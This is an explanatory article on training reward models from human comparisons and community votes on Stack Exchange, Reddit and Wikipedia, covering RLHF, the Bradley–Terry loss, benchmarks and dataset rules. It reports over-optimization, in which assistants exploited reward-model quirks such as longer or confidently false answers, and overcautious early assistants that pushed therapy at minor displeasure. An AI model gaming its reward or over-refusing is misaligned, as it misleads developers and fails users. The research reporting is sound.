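# Training reward models on community votes and human comparisons

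## What are reward models, human comparisons and community votes?

A reward model, which some papers call a preference model, is a neural network that takes a request and one possible response and outputs a score, a single number predicting how much people would prefer that response. Developers of AI assistants use it in place of human judges because training an assistant requires judging far more responses than people could read. The network learns what people prefer from comparison pairs. Each pair has two responses to the same request, one labeled better and the other worse.

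The labels can come from people whom a developer asks to judge responses for training, and the resulting labelled pairs are called human comparisons. Labels can also come from community votes, the upvotes and downvotes that users of public sites give for their own reasons and that developers later reuse. The most relevant sites here are Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, and Reddit, a large collection of discussion boards.

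### From predicting text to answering requests

A language model is a network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. It writes by picking a likely token, adding it to the text and repeating. In pretraining, the long first phase of training, the developer runs hundreds of billions of tokens or more of web pages, books and code through the network and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, so that it predicts each next token better.

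A pretrained model continues text rather than answering questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gave Llama 3.1 405B, a pretrained model from Meta, the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It completed the sentence with George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training of the kind this section describes, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

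Fine-tuning further trains a pretrained network on a smaller, more specific dataset. The simplest kind uses requests paired with good answers and trains the model to predict those answers token by token. This teaches the question-and-answer format well enough, but someone has to write the answers, and the model gets no examples of what to avoid. Lambert points out that telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one, for both people and AI systems. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes advantage of this.

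Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error: a system tries an action, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned high rewards. In a video game the score can serve as the reward. No such score exists for helpfulness, so RLHF has to build one out of human judgments. The version that OpenAI published in 2022 for its InstructGPT models became the standard recipe, and Lambert sets it out in three steps:

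1. Fine-tune a pretrained language model on roughly 10,000 requests with good answers.
2. Let the model write competing responses to a large set of requests (InstructGPT used 33,000), ask people which responses are better, and train a reward model on their choices.
3. Let the language model write fresh responses (InstructGPT used 31,000 requests here), score each one with the reward model, and adjust the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

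The assistant therefore learns from the human choices only indirectly, through the reward model's scores. The reward model usually starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model from step 1, with the next-token output replaced by one that produces a score.

Learning from comparisons began with tasks outside language. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained simulated robots and agents that play Atari games from people's choices between video clips one to two seconds long. It taught new behaviors, such as a backflip, with about an hour of human judging. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to language models that summarize Reddit posts, using 64,832 comparisons by hired labelers. People preferred the resulting summaries to those written by the people who posted.

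RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. When a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and code, developers often use the result as the reward. Reward models remain useful where no such check exists, including for tone, clarity and most ordinary advice.

### One request, from two answers to a changed assistant

Suppose a user writes that they have to give a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. Lambert offers two responses. Response A bluntly tells the user to practice the slides a few times, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. Response B says that the panic is a normal reaction, suggests a single practice run, and tells the user to choose the one or two points the audience should remember and then rest.

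A judge reads both and picks B. The pair goes into the training data with B labeled better and A worse, and the judge's reasons usually stay behind. B need not be a good answer in any absolute sense, since the label records only that it beat A. After training on thousands of such pairs from many judges, the reward model might score B at 1.3 and A at 0.4. (These numbers are invented for illustration, and only the gap between them carries meaning.)

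Reinforcement learning then proceeds without the judge. The language model writes a batch of new responses to this and many other requests. The reward model scores them, and each update makes the tokens of high-scoring responses a little more probable and those of low-scoring responses a little less probable. After many updates, the assistant more often responds to a nervous user with some reassurance and a short plan. It does this even for requests that no judge saw, which is the purpose of training a reward model. For the same reason, a mistake in the scores can affect responses to many requests.

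Developers can also use the same scores without training the language model any further. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N responses to one request and the system keeps the one with the highest score. If four responses score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user gets the first. Stiennon and colleagues tried this with N as high as 512. The drawback is that the language model has to write N responses every time a user wants one.

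Researchers check a reward model before relying on it by testing it on comparison pairs held out of training. Held-out accuracy is the share of these pairs in which the model scores the response that people chose above the one they rejected. Guessing gets 50%, and a perfect score is out of reach because the judges disagree with one another. Stiennon and colleagues tested their reward model on summaries of news articles, a kind of text absent from its training comparisons. It matched the labelers' choices 66.5% of the time, and the labelers matched one another 66.9% of the time. An accuracy in the sixties can therefore be close to the best that the labels allow, so an accuracy figure means little without the level of human agreement.

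A reward model with high held-out accuracy can also become unreliable when a language model is trained heavily against it. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarizers against one reward model, optimizing some more heavily than others. Light training improved the summaries, according to the labelers. With more training, the labelers liked the summaries less even though the predicted preference stayed high, and with the most training, the scores ran opposite to what people preferred. The language model had learned to produce kinds of text that the reward model scored too highly. Developers usually guard against this with a penalty that grows as the language model moves away from its starting point.

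### Why human comparisons are scarce

Lambert says that buyers of preference data typically contract with a specialist vendor, which delivers weekly batches over about six weeks. He puts a smaller contract at around $500,000. The first batches serve partly to calibrate the instructions, and the buyer should expect to discard a larger share of them than of later ones. Cheaper arrangements exist. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a project to build reward models from a mixture of human and automatic labeling, puts the cost of a human-annotated pair at between $0.10 and $0.70. However, the project had fewer than 20 annotators, who together produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 in total.

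Comparing text takes longer than comparing video clips because people have to read it. The contractors who compared clips for Christiano and colleagues needed three to five seconds per judgment. For text, *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports ten seconds to five minutes per pair, and Stiennon and colleagues report that labelers spent thousands of hours on their training set. Even if the total was only two thousand hours, their 64,832 comparisons would have taken nearly two minutes each on average, even though the summaries were only a sentence or two long.

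A judge also has to pay attention and be able to tell which reply is better. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, had contractors on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace talk to two models at a time and choose the more helpful and honest replies. Over about 6,000 comparisons, the ratings rose steadily with model size up to 13 billion parameters, then barely changed between 13 billion and 52 billion. Askell and colleagues attributed the plateau to the contractors, who had only simple instructions and an incentive to finish quickly, rather than to the two largest models being equally good. They did not test this interpretation with better-trained judges, but if it is right, reliable comparisons get harder to collect as models improve.

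Careful management helps, but labelers still often disagree. Stiennon and colleagues paid by the hour so that nobody gained by rushing, trained their labelers on shared examples, answered their questions in a chat room and dismissed the weakest performers. Their labelers still agreed only 72% of the time. Some of the disagreement is presumably carelessness, but some pairs have no clear winner. In one case, labelers compared two summaries of a bride-to-be's post about her anxiety over shopping for a dress. One summary covered more of the post but misstated what troubled her, while the other was accurate but left most of the post out. Four labelers chose the first and three chose the second. *RMB* (2024), a newer benchmark for reward models, reports similar noise among students paid to compare responses. They agreed 70% of the time on which response was more helpful and 86% of the time on which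 was more harmless.

Several judgments on the same pair would reduce the noise. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. They still bought one label for most pairs, because three labels on one pair cost as much as one label on each of three pairs.

Human comparisons also become less useful over time, so a developer cannot buy one large set and use it for years. Lambert reports that they work best when the responses come from the model in training or a closely related one, since each family of models has its own writing style and the reward model has to distinguish good responses from bad ones in that style. Many teams that cannot afford new comparisons have another AI model judge the responses, though Lambert notes that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

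### Votes, and where they fit in training

Community votes have almost none of these supply problems. Readers of Stack Exchange and Reddit have been voting for years, nobody has to recruit or pay them, and the results are public. A developer can take two answers to the same question and label the one with more net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) as better. Making millions of these pairs costs little more than processing the files.

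The developer cannot choose the question that the voters were answering. A labeler in an RLHF project sees two responses side by side, with instructions about what counts as better. A forum reader may have seen only one of the answers, had no such instructions, and may have upvoted it because it fixed a bug or because it was funny. The ranking combines many such votes from different people who never compared the two answers. People also wrote most of the forum answers, at least in the older data, whereas the reward model will eventually have to score a language model's writing.

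So there is plenty of data that measures roughly the right thing, and a little that measures it more directly. Askell and colleagues proposed to use both in a fixed order. Between pretraining and fine-tuning they inserted a stage that they called preference model pretraining, or PMP, in which the network learns from large public collections of comparisons before it meets the small and expensive ones. They used these amounts of data:

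| Stage | Training data | Typical size |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model pretraining | Mostly web text and books, with some code | 400 billion tokens |
| PMP | Pairs from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia | Millions of pairs |
| Fine-tuning | Small sets of more specific comparisons | Thousands to tens of thousands of pairs |

The same network goes through all three stages, keeping its parameters from one to the next. Pretraining teaches it language, PMP teaches it broadly which texts people rate above others, and fine-tuning fits it to the judgments the developer cares about. PMP data comes from votes, except for the Wikipedia pairs, which each compare a page with a version that an editor quickly reverted as suspected vandalism.

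The extra stage, PMP, is meant to improve sample efficiency, which is the accuracy a reward model gains from a given number of human comparisons. To measure this, Askell and colleagues fine-tuned networks with and without PMP on the same small sets, such as 500 or 5,000 pairs, and compared their accuracy on held-out data. One source of pairs was the collection of summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had paid people to judge. The others were tests of common sense and moral judgment that Askell's team had recast as pairs, so they were not human comparisons in the sense used here.

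## How does a reward model learn to score a dialogue response?

A reward model for dialogue is a language model with a different last layer. At every token, a language model computes a long list of numbers that summarizes the text so far. The output layer normally turns this list into a probability for each token in the vocabulary, which had about 65,000 tokens in Anthropic's 2021 models. Developers make a reward model by replacing that layer with a small one that turns the list into a single number, the score.

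### From a conversation to one number

The input is the whole conversation so far, ending with the user's latest message, followed by one candidate response. To compare two responses, a developer runs the network twice on the same conversation, once with each response. The network never processes the two responses together, so the score of one doesn't depend on the other.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, applied this design to chat assistants at Anthropic. They trained reward models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters to score the last response in a conversation given the earlier turns, because a good reply to one question can be useless as a reply to another.

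The network produces a list of numbers at every token, so developers have to choose where to read the score. It processes text from left to right, so only the final position reflects the complete response. Askell and colleagues therefore ended every text with a special end-of-context token and read the score there. This raised accuracy for reward models with and without PMP.

Askell and colleagues offered two likely reasons why the end-of-context token improved accuracy. First, the last few words of a text can reverse its meaning. "You can take both medicines" is different advice if "but not together" follows, and the token shows that the text is complete. Second, without the token, the network also has to produce a sensible score at every point where the text might end, which makes the task harder and vaguer. They measured the gain but did not test the two explanations separately.

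### From a judge's choice to a loss

Judges pick the better response but never assign a score, so the developer needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. It assumes that the probability of preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores, r_A and r_B:

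> P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

Here exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as A's lead grows.

Training adjusts the network so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible under this formula. The quantity to reduce is called the loss. For one comparison pair, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the judge's choice, which works out to:

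> loss = log(1 + exp(r_bad − r_good))

Some values show how it behaves:

| Score of the better response minus score of the worse | Predicted chance that a judge picks the better one | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 0 (a tie) | 50% | 0.69 |
| −1 (wrong order) | 27% | 1.31 |
| −3 (wrong order) | 5% | 3.05 |

In the earlier example of the nervous presenter, the reassuring response scored 1.3 and the blunt one 0.4. From that difference of 0.9, the model predicts a 71% chance that a person would prefer the reassuring response, which gives a loss of 0.34.

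Each training step changes the parameters to raise the better response's score and lower the other's. The strength of this push equals the probability that the network assigned to the wrong choice. The push is 0.27 when the better response leads by 1, 0.5 when the scores are tied, and 0.73 when the worse response leads by 1. Pairs that the network already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore change it very little.

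The same loss also works when judges disagree. Suppose 73% of judges would pick A from a certain kind of pair and 27% would pick B. Scoring A far above B would make the loss small on most of those labels but very large on the rest. The average loss is lowest when A's score is 1 higher than B's, because the predicted preference then matches the actual split. The network therefore learns a smaller gap between scores when judges disagree more, provided it has seen enough similar pairs.

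### Why a single score means nothing, and how Elo helps

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores in a pair, so adding 10 to both leaves the loss unchanged. The added amount can also differ between conversations. If every response to a cooking question gained 10 points and every response to a legal question lost 10, the reward model would fit its human comparisons just as well. A cooking answer that scores 2 is therefore not necessarily better than a legal answer that scores −1, and a positive score does not mean that a response is good.

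This does no harm in best-of-N sampling, where all the candidates answer the same request. But it matters when researchers compare two reward models, since one may give higher scores throughout. Bai and colleagues dealt with this by subtracting each model's average score on several thousand held-out texts from its scores.

Score differences are easier to interpret on the Elo scale used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Under Bradley–Terry, a lead of one score unit means odds of e to 1, so one unit equals 400/ln(10), or about 174 Elo points. A response that leads by two units, or about 347 points, has an 88% predicted chance of being preferred.

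Bai and colleagues used this conversion to compare the scores with people's choices between whole assistants. A single scale cannot represent every pattern of human choices, and they warned against adding up leads. If A leads B by two units and B leads C by two, adding the leads puts A four units ahead of C, with a 98% chance of winning, but they expected the true advantage to be smaller.

### Anthropic's dialogue comparisons

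To collect human comparisons for dialogue, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers chat with a model, usually one with 52 billion parameters. At each of the model's turns, the worker saw two responses and chose one, and the conversation continued from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

The workers did one of two tasks. For the helpfulness data, they asked for help with any text-based task, such as editing a document or discussing a decision, and chose the more helpful and honest response. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behavior and chose the more harmful response, so the other one counts as better. Attacking a model like this to find its weaknesses is called red-teaming.

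The data came in three batches, as the models behind the interface improved:

| Batch | Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A language model trained to behave as if it had first read a set of example conversations | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best-of-N | The same kind of model, with a reward model picking the best response, usually from 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
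| Online | Models trained with RLHF and updated about weekly for five weeks | 22,000 | None |

Workers could also mark how strongly they preferred a response. Bai and colleagues discarded comparisons with the weakest preference and weighted the rest equally. The reward models therefore learned only from pairs in which a worker saw some difference, and their test accuracy would presumably have been lower if the near-ties had been kept.

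The instructions left "helpful" and "harmful" largely to the workers' own judgment. The team also decided which workers to keep based on how well they wrote in the chats, assuming that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations would also judge well. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers chose the same response only about 63% of the time, which Bai and colleagues called poor compared with similar projects, including Stiennon's. The workers knew that lying did not count as helpful, yet they often chose responses with web links that did not work.

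The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. This is possible because a reward model learns from many workers, so some of their individual errors cancel out. But the sample was small, and Bai and colleagues suspected it was unrepresentative because the reward model's accuracy was several points lower on it than on the full test set.

### Accuracy and calibration

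All of these reward models had gone through PMP before they saw any of the dialogue comparisons, so their accuracy reflects both stages. For helpfulness data alone, Bai and colleagues fitted a rough formula, in which P is the number of parameters, D is the number of comparisons and log is the natural logarithm:

> accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 × log(P / 100 billion) + 0.015 × log(D / 80,000)

It gives an accuracy of about 71.5% for a model with 52 billion parameters trained on 80,000 comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons would add about 3.5 percentage points, and ten times as many parameters about 1.6. Going from 80,000 comparisons to 800,000 therefore brings the same gain as going from 8,000 to 80,000, but takes 720,000 new judgments instead of 72,000. These quickly diminishing returns are a large part of why cheaper data is appealing.

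The formula does not fit every kind of comparison. The trends were less regular when the training data mixed helpfulness and harmlessness. On Stiennon's summary comparisons, accuracy changed abruptly between models with a few hundred million parameters and those with a few billion, and no simple curve fit the results.

Conversation length had little effect on accuracy, which was somewhat higher on the first exchange and then stayed nearly constant. The quality of the responses mattered more. A reward model trained on all three batches reached 74% accuracy on held-out pairs from the base batch, 70% on the best-of-N batch and 67% on the online batch. As the assistants improved, the two responses in a pair became harder to tell apart.

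Some errors had more to do with honesty than with fine distinctions. Bai and colleagues also tested their reward models on a small set of response pairs that Anthropic staff wrote to test for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The best reward model got 86% right, compared with a reported average of 75% for people, but it strongly preferred the worse response in three pairs. In one of these, a user asks how US presidential elections work. The honest response says it doesn't know. The other is a fluent explanation that says there are 270 electors (there are 538) and that a candidate needs 250 of their votes to win (a candidate needs 270). The reward model scored the false explanation far higher.

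Accuracy depends only on which of two responses scores higher, while calibration depends on the size of the gap. When a well-calibrated reward model predicts a 73% preference for a response, people pick it about 73% of the time. Bai and colleagues grouped held-out pairs by score difference and compared the accuracy in each group with the Bradley–Terry prediction. Reward models trained only on helpfulness data matched the prediction very closely. Those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident, so people agreed with them more often than the scores implied. Askell and colleagues had also found good calibration on summaries, except in their smallest model.

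Good calibration makes the scores more useful as rewards because a given gain in score corresponds to a known gain in human preference. The calibration check covers only responses like those in the comparison data, but reinforcement learning pushes a language model towards responses with unusually high scores.

### Over-optimization

Stiennon and colleagues had already found, when training summarizers, that heavy training against a reward model can raise the scores while people like the results less, which is called over-optimization. The direct way to detect it is to have people judge the assistant repeatedly during training, which is slow and costly. Bai and colleagues used a cheaper test. They split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. One model supplied the rewards during reinforcement learning, and the other only scored the assistant's responses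 from time to time.

If the assistant is really improving, its scores from the reward model used for training and from the independent one should rise together. They did for roughly the first 150,000 training samples, which are responses written during reinforcement learning, not human comparisons. After that, the training reward model gave higher scores than the independent one, because the assistant had begun to exploit peculiarities that the two models did not share. Larger reward models were more robust to this than smaller ones.

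This test can miss weaknesses that both reward models share, such as overrating confident but false explanations, because these would not make their scores diverge. The models could share weaknesses because both halves of the data came from the same workers using the same interface. The 150,000 figure marks where these two models began to disagree, but over-optimization by human standards may have started earlier.

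For the final assistants, Bai and colleagues calculated much larger Elo gains from reward-model scores than from crowdworkers' choices. Much of the difference arose because the reward model scored single responses added to existing conversations, whereas the crowdworkers talked with the competing assistants from the start. The rest probably reflects errors in the scores.

Over-optimization led some early assistants to recommend therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed the slightest displeasure. Bai and colleagues traced this to the harmlessness data, in which a refusal or a stock caution was enough for a high score. Training had pushed harmlessness too far before the assistants were helpful enough. Increasing the share of ordinary requests for help partly fixed the problem.

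The standard safeguard is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, but the penalty here was tiny. The reward was the score minus 0.001 times the KL divergence, which measures how far the assistant's output probabilities had moved from the starting model's. The divergence was usually below 100, so the penalty usually lowered the reward by less than 0.1, and Bai and colleagues thought it might be unnecessary.

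The team collected the online batch to get human judgments of high-scoring responses, where the reward models were weakest. To check that it helped, they trained two assistants on equal amounts of data, one using 44,000 base comparisons and the other using an even mixture of the three batches. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the assistant trained on the mixture.

### What later tests contain

For most of this period, each research group tested reward models on its own held-out pairs, which made results hard to compare. *RewardBench* (2024) introduced a shared test. Its items cover chat, reasoning and safety, and each has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. Other tests soon followed, and the Qwen team later scored its WorldPM models on several of them.

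Two of these tests check whether a reward model responds to appearance rather than content. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of the field, describes RM-Bench as a test of sensitivity to small changes in content and of resistance to style. A good reward model should give a lower score to a response with a small error, even if that response looks more polished. OffsetBias (Park et al., 2024) is a collection of comparison data meant to correct biases in automatic judges, and researchers have used it both to train reward models and to test them. *RMB*, whose student judges often disagreed, instead aims for breadth, covering 49 kinds of real-world request.

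Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024), has two parts. The first contains 16,038 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people put a question to two anonymous AI models and vote for the better answer. The votes came from 6,120 people, and the questions were in more than 121 languages. The second has 2,555 prompts in mathematics, science, general knowledge, coding and instruction following, each with 32 responses that a program can mark as right or wrong. In choosing between a right and a wrong response from the same model, the best reward model averaged only 69% accuracy, and a baseline named for its reliance on length got 46%, slightly worse than guessing.

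The main successor to the 2024 test is RewardBench 2. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, assembled 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. Most earlier tests had reused prompts from public benchmarks, which developers may also have used for training. Except in one section, each prompt comes with one good response and three bad ones, so guessing gets 25% instead of 50%. There are six sections:

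- Factuality tests whether a reward model can spot factual errors.
- Precise instruction following uses constraints that a program can check, such as answering without the letter u.
- Math covers problems from middle-school to college level.
- Safety tests whether the right responses comply and the right ones refuse.
- Focus contrasts an answer to the question with answers that drift off topic.
- Ties has questions with several correct answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. Every correct answer should score above every wrong one, with only small gaps among the correct ones.

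Reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. The highest scorer in the published results, an 8-billion-parameter model from the Skywork project, averaged 84.1% but got only 66.3% on precise instruction following.

Researchers were still using these tests in 2026. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) reports results on both versions of RewardBench but leaves out the Ties section because its method has a judge pick one best response.

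### Does higher accuracy mean a better assistant?

Frick and colleagues tested this by training assistants with different reward models and seeing which ones people liked. They used nine reward models that ranked well on RewardBench. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model's scores determined which response in a pair counted as better. The team then trained a copy of the Llama model on each set of pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns directly from such pairs without reinforcement learning. Visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes on the trained models without knowing which was which.

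The best of the nine assistants rated 1216 on the site's Elo-style scale, and the Llama model before this training rated 1178. By the Elo formula, people would prefer the assistant to the original model about 55% of the time. Four of the nine rated slightly below the original, though within the margin of error. Among the measures in PPE, plain accuracy on human votes best predicted these ratings, with a correlation of up to 0.77, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. A reward model's scores in its weakest categories predicted the ratings slightly better than its average score did, perhaps because training exploits any weak spot. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the ratings.

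That negative result comes from only nine reward models, all chosen for doing well on RewardBench, and correlations are unstable over such a narrow range of scores. It is good evidence that RewardBench could no longer distinguish the leading models, but not that high scorers are worse in general.

Malik and colleagues covered a wider range and found that the answer depends on how the developer uses the scores. In best-of-N sampling, 113 reward models each picked one of 16 responses to questions from standard benchmarks. Their RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the responses they picked. The relationship was much weaker for reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm that Anthropic had also used. Here 17 reward models trained the same model, an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 that averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks beforehand. Five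 of them show the pattern:

| Starting point of the reward model | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Tülu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tülu | 21.9 | 39.7 | 54.2 |
| Tülu | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

(The last two columns use different sets of benchmarks, so only comparisons within a column are valid.)

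Very poor reward models produced poor assistants, but above a score of about 50, higher accuracy brought no visible gain from PPO. The reward model with the highest score in the table was also the best at picking responses, yet PPO with it hardly improved the assistant. It had started from a Llama model that was fine-tuned differently from the Tülu assistant, although both came from the same pretrained network. Malik and colleagues concluded that a reward model for reinforcement learning should come from the same model lineage as the assistant, and that developers should copy the recipe of a top-ranked reward model instead of using the model itself. They found the same pattern on RM-Bench, PPE and the first RewardBench.

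*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also reports that a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily lead to a better assistant on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. Reinforcement learning with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise scores by making responses longer, while a 72-billion-parameter one kept length much more stable and gave better results after a correction for style. In *R-Align* (2026), two reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict performed about equally on standard tests. Each then trained a copy of the same assistant. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but on independent benchmarks one assistant kept improving while the other collapsed.

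Part of the explanation may be that accuracy counts every wrongly ordered pair as equally serious. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out that some of these mistakes do no harm during reinforcement learning and a few even help. Its alternative measures, which weight each mistake by the damage it is likely to do, usually tracked the quality of the trained assistant better than accuracy did, though the correlations were still weak in some experiments.

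## How are community votes turned into training pairs?

A forum stores a vote total for each reply. To turn these totals into training pairs, a developer has to decide which replies to compare, how to rank them by their votes, and which pairs to discard. Two developers who make these decisions differently can put opposite labels on the same two replies.

### DialogRPT, an early system built on Reddit feedback

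In 2020, Microsoft trained DialogRPT, a set of models, on 133 million pairs built from Reddit feedback. Its developers wanted chatbots to give replies that people would find engaging, and they used the feedback to measure engagement. They started from DialoGPT, a version of the GPT-2 language model adapted to conversation. They trained one model to predict upvotes and others to predict how many direct replies a comment would get or how long a discussion it would start.

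Raw feedback depends on much more than the comment itself. A dull comment under a famous post can collect more votes than an excellent one under a post that few people read. The developers therefore had the models compare two replies instead of predicting totals. They chose pairs where few other factors could explain the difference in feedback. If both replies answer the same message, for example, the popularity of the post can't explain why one did better.

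The training pairs included narrow wins, but the published instructions for validation on held-out data keep only less noisy pairs. In the upvote task, the two replies must be at least 20 votes apart. In the two tasks based on replies, the minimum gap is 4. Accuracy on these pairs shows how well a model handles clear cases but is little evidence of how it handles close ones.

The models predicted Reddit feedback far better than perplexity did, a standard measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. But their target differs from what an assistant's developer usually wants. A provocative comment can start a long argument without helping anyone, so a model trained on reply counts may learn to score provocative comments higher.

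### Anthropic's score for Stack Exchange answers

For their PMP data, Askell and colleagues wrote one rule for each of their three sources. Stack Exchange gave them two signals to combine. Readers vote answers up or down, and the person who asked the question can mark an answer as accepted. The rule turns both into a single score:

> score = log2(1 + votes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the asker accepted the answer

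Here log2(x) is the power to which 2 must be raised to give x, so log2(16) is 4. Answers with a negative vote total score −1. (The published rule uses the word "upvotes", but a plain count of upvotes can't be negative, so it must mean net votes.)

The rounding groups answers into bands that get wider as the votes increase:

| Net votes | Score if not accepted | Score if accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
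| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 to 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 to 10 | 3 | 4 |
| 11 to 21 | 4 | 5 |
| 22 to 44 | 5 | 6 |
| 45 to 89 | 6 | 7 |

For each question, Askell and colleagues sampled two answers with different scores and labeled the higher-scoring one as better. They skipped questions where no two scores differed. This left 5.8 million pairs for training and 59,000 for testing.

Taking a logarithm never changes which of two answers has more votes, so the formula affects the labels in only two ways. First, it creates ties. Answers with 21 and 11 votes both score 4, so they can't form a pair unless the asker accepted one of them, even though a one-vote lead is enough when the totals are 1 and 0. Second, accepting an answer raises its score about as much as doubling its votes, which is equivalent to a few more votes for an answer with 3 and roughly 80 more for an answer with 80.

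The reward model is trained on which text in a pair scored higher, not on the scores, so a win by 5 to 4 is treated the same as a win by 9 to 0. Before training, Askell and colleagues also applied binarization, which replaces each ranked pair with two new pairs, one for each text. Each new pair contains the same text labeled GOOD and labeled BAD, with the correct label ranked higher.

### Reddit threads and Wikipedia repairs

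Reddit discussions branch as people comment on a post and reply to each other's comments. For each training pair, Askell and colleagues sampled two chains of comments under the same post that were identical except for the last comment. They treated the chain whose last comment had more upvotes as the better one.

Suppose someone posts on Reddit that they want to build a gaming computer. A commenter asks about the budget, the poster says $800, and two people reply with different lists of parts. One list gets 40 upvotes and the other gets 6. Both texts in the pair contain the post, the budget question and the poster's answer, and only the list of parts differs. A Reddit pair can therefore have several turns of conversation before the response, much like the dialogue comparisons that Anthropic later collected from crowdworkers. Each text in a Stack Exchange pair has only a question and an answer.

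This rule does not use a logarithm, a bonus for acceptance, or the time the comments appeared. Most of the quality control comes from the choice of subreddits, Reddit's topic boards. Askell and colleagues used 50 that they believed had the best data, and filtered out deleted comments and comments by bots. The list includes AskHistorians and askscience, where people come for informed answers, but also Showerthoughts and mildlyinteresting, where voters may want a joke.

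The Reddit set excludes AmItheAsshole, a board where readers judge who was in the wrong in a personal conflict, because its content overlaps with one of the moral judgment tests used to measure the benefit of PMP. With it included, a better result on that test might only have shown that the network had already seen similar material. The finished set has 1.1 million training pairs and 11,000 test pairs.

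The Wikipedia pairs, which don't involve votes, come from the site's public edit history. Editors often leave a short note explaining their changes, and Askell and colleagues used these notes to find edits that undid suspected vandalism, such as misleading, false or irrelevant text. They treated the page after the edit as the better text and the page before it as the worse one.

To keep the texts short, they used only the sections that an edit had changed and made a separate pair from each, so an edit that repaired three sections produced three pairs. They also removed links, citations, data tables and image placeholders, and dropped uninteresting sections such as bibliographies. This gave 1.4 million training pairs and 14,000 test pairs.

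A Wikipedia pair consists of a page title, a section title and two versions of the section, with no question or answer. The label comes from one editor's decision instead of many readers' votes. The two versions may share nearly every sentence, so a reward model has to find the damage to tell them apart, which is a different skill from judging which of two complete answers is more useful.

The three sets together contain 8.3 million training pairs. About 70% come from Stack Exchange, 13% from Reddit and 17% from Wikipedia, whose pairs are not based on votes.

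Askell and colleagues also built pairs from only the winning comments. They trained a language model to imitate the better Reddit texts, then replaced the worse text in each pair with one that the model had written. The new set had as many pairs as the original, with the human text in each labeled better and the model's text labeled worse. This method needs no votes on a losing answer, so any good piece of human writing can be paired with a model's attempt at the same subject. The labels depend on the human text always being better, which was a safer assumption with a model of 2.7 billion parameters in 2021 than it would be with a current one.

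### Stanford's timing rule

An early comment has longer to collect votes and is seen by more readers, so it may score higher without being a better answer. Kawin Ethayarajh and three colleagues at Stanford designed the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) to address this problem. They released it in 2023 with 385,563 pairs from 18 subreddits.

SHP keeps a pair of comments only if the one with the higher score was not posted before the other. If the later comment has the higher score, a head start can't explain its lead. If the earlier comment has the higher score, it may be better or it may just have had more readers, and there is no way to tell which from the votes. SHP leaves that pair out, even though the earlier comment will often be better.

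(The dataset's documentation contradicts itself on this point. One item in its list of selection criteria requires the preferred comment to be the earlier one. But the introduction explains the opposite rule, and the data includes a field for how many seconds later the preferred comment appeared, which is never negative. The item in the list is almost certainly a slip.)

The timing test discards more than half of all possible pairs, because earlier comments tend to score higher. If timing had no effect on votes, it would discard about half. The share discarded also varies by post. A post with ten comments has 45 possible pairs, and the number that pass ranges from none, if scores fall steadily with time, to all 45, if every comment outscores all the earlier ones.

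The Stanford team added several other conditions:

- Both comments reply directly to the post, so there is no longer conversation to take into account.
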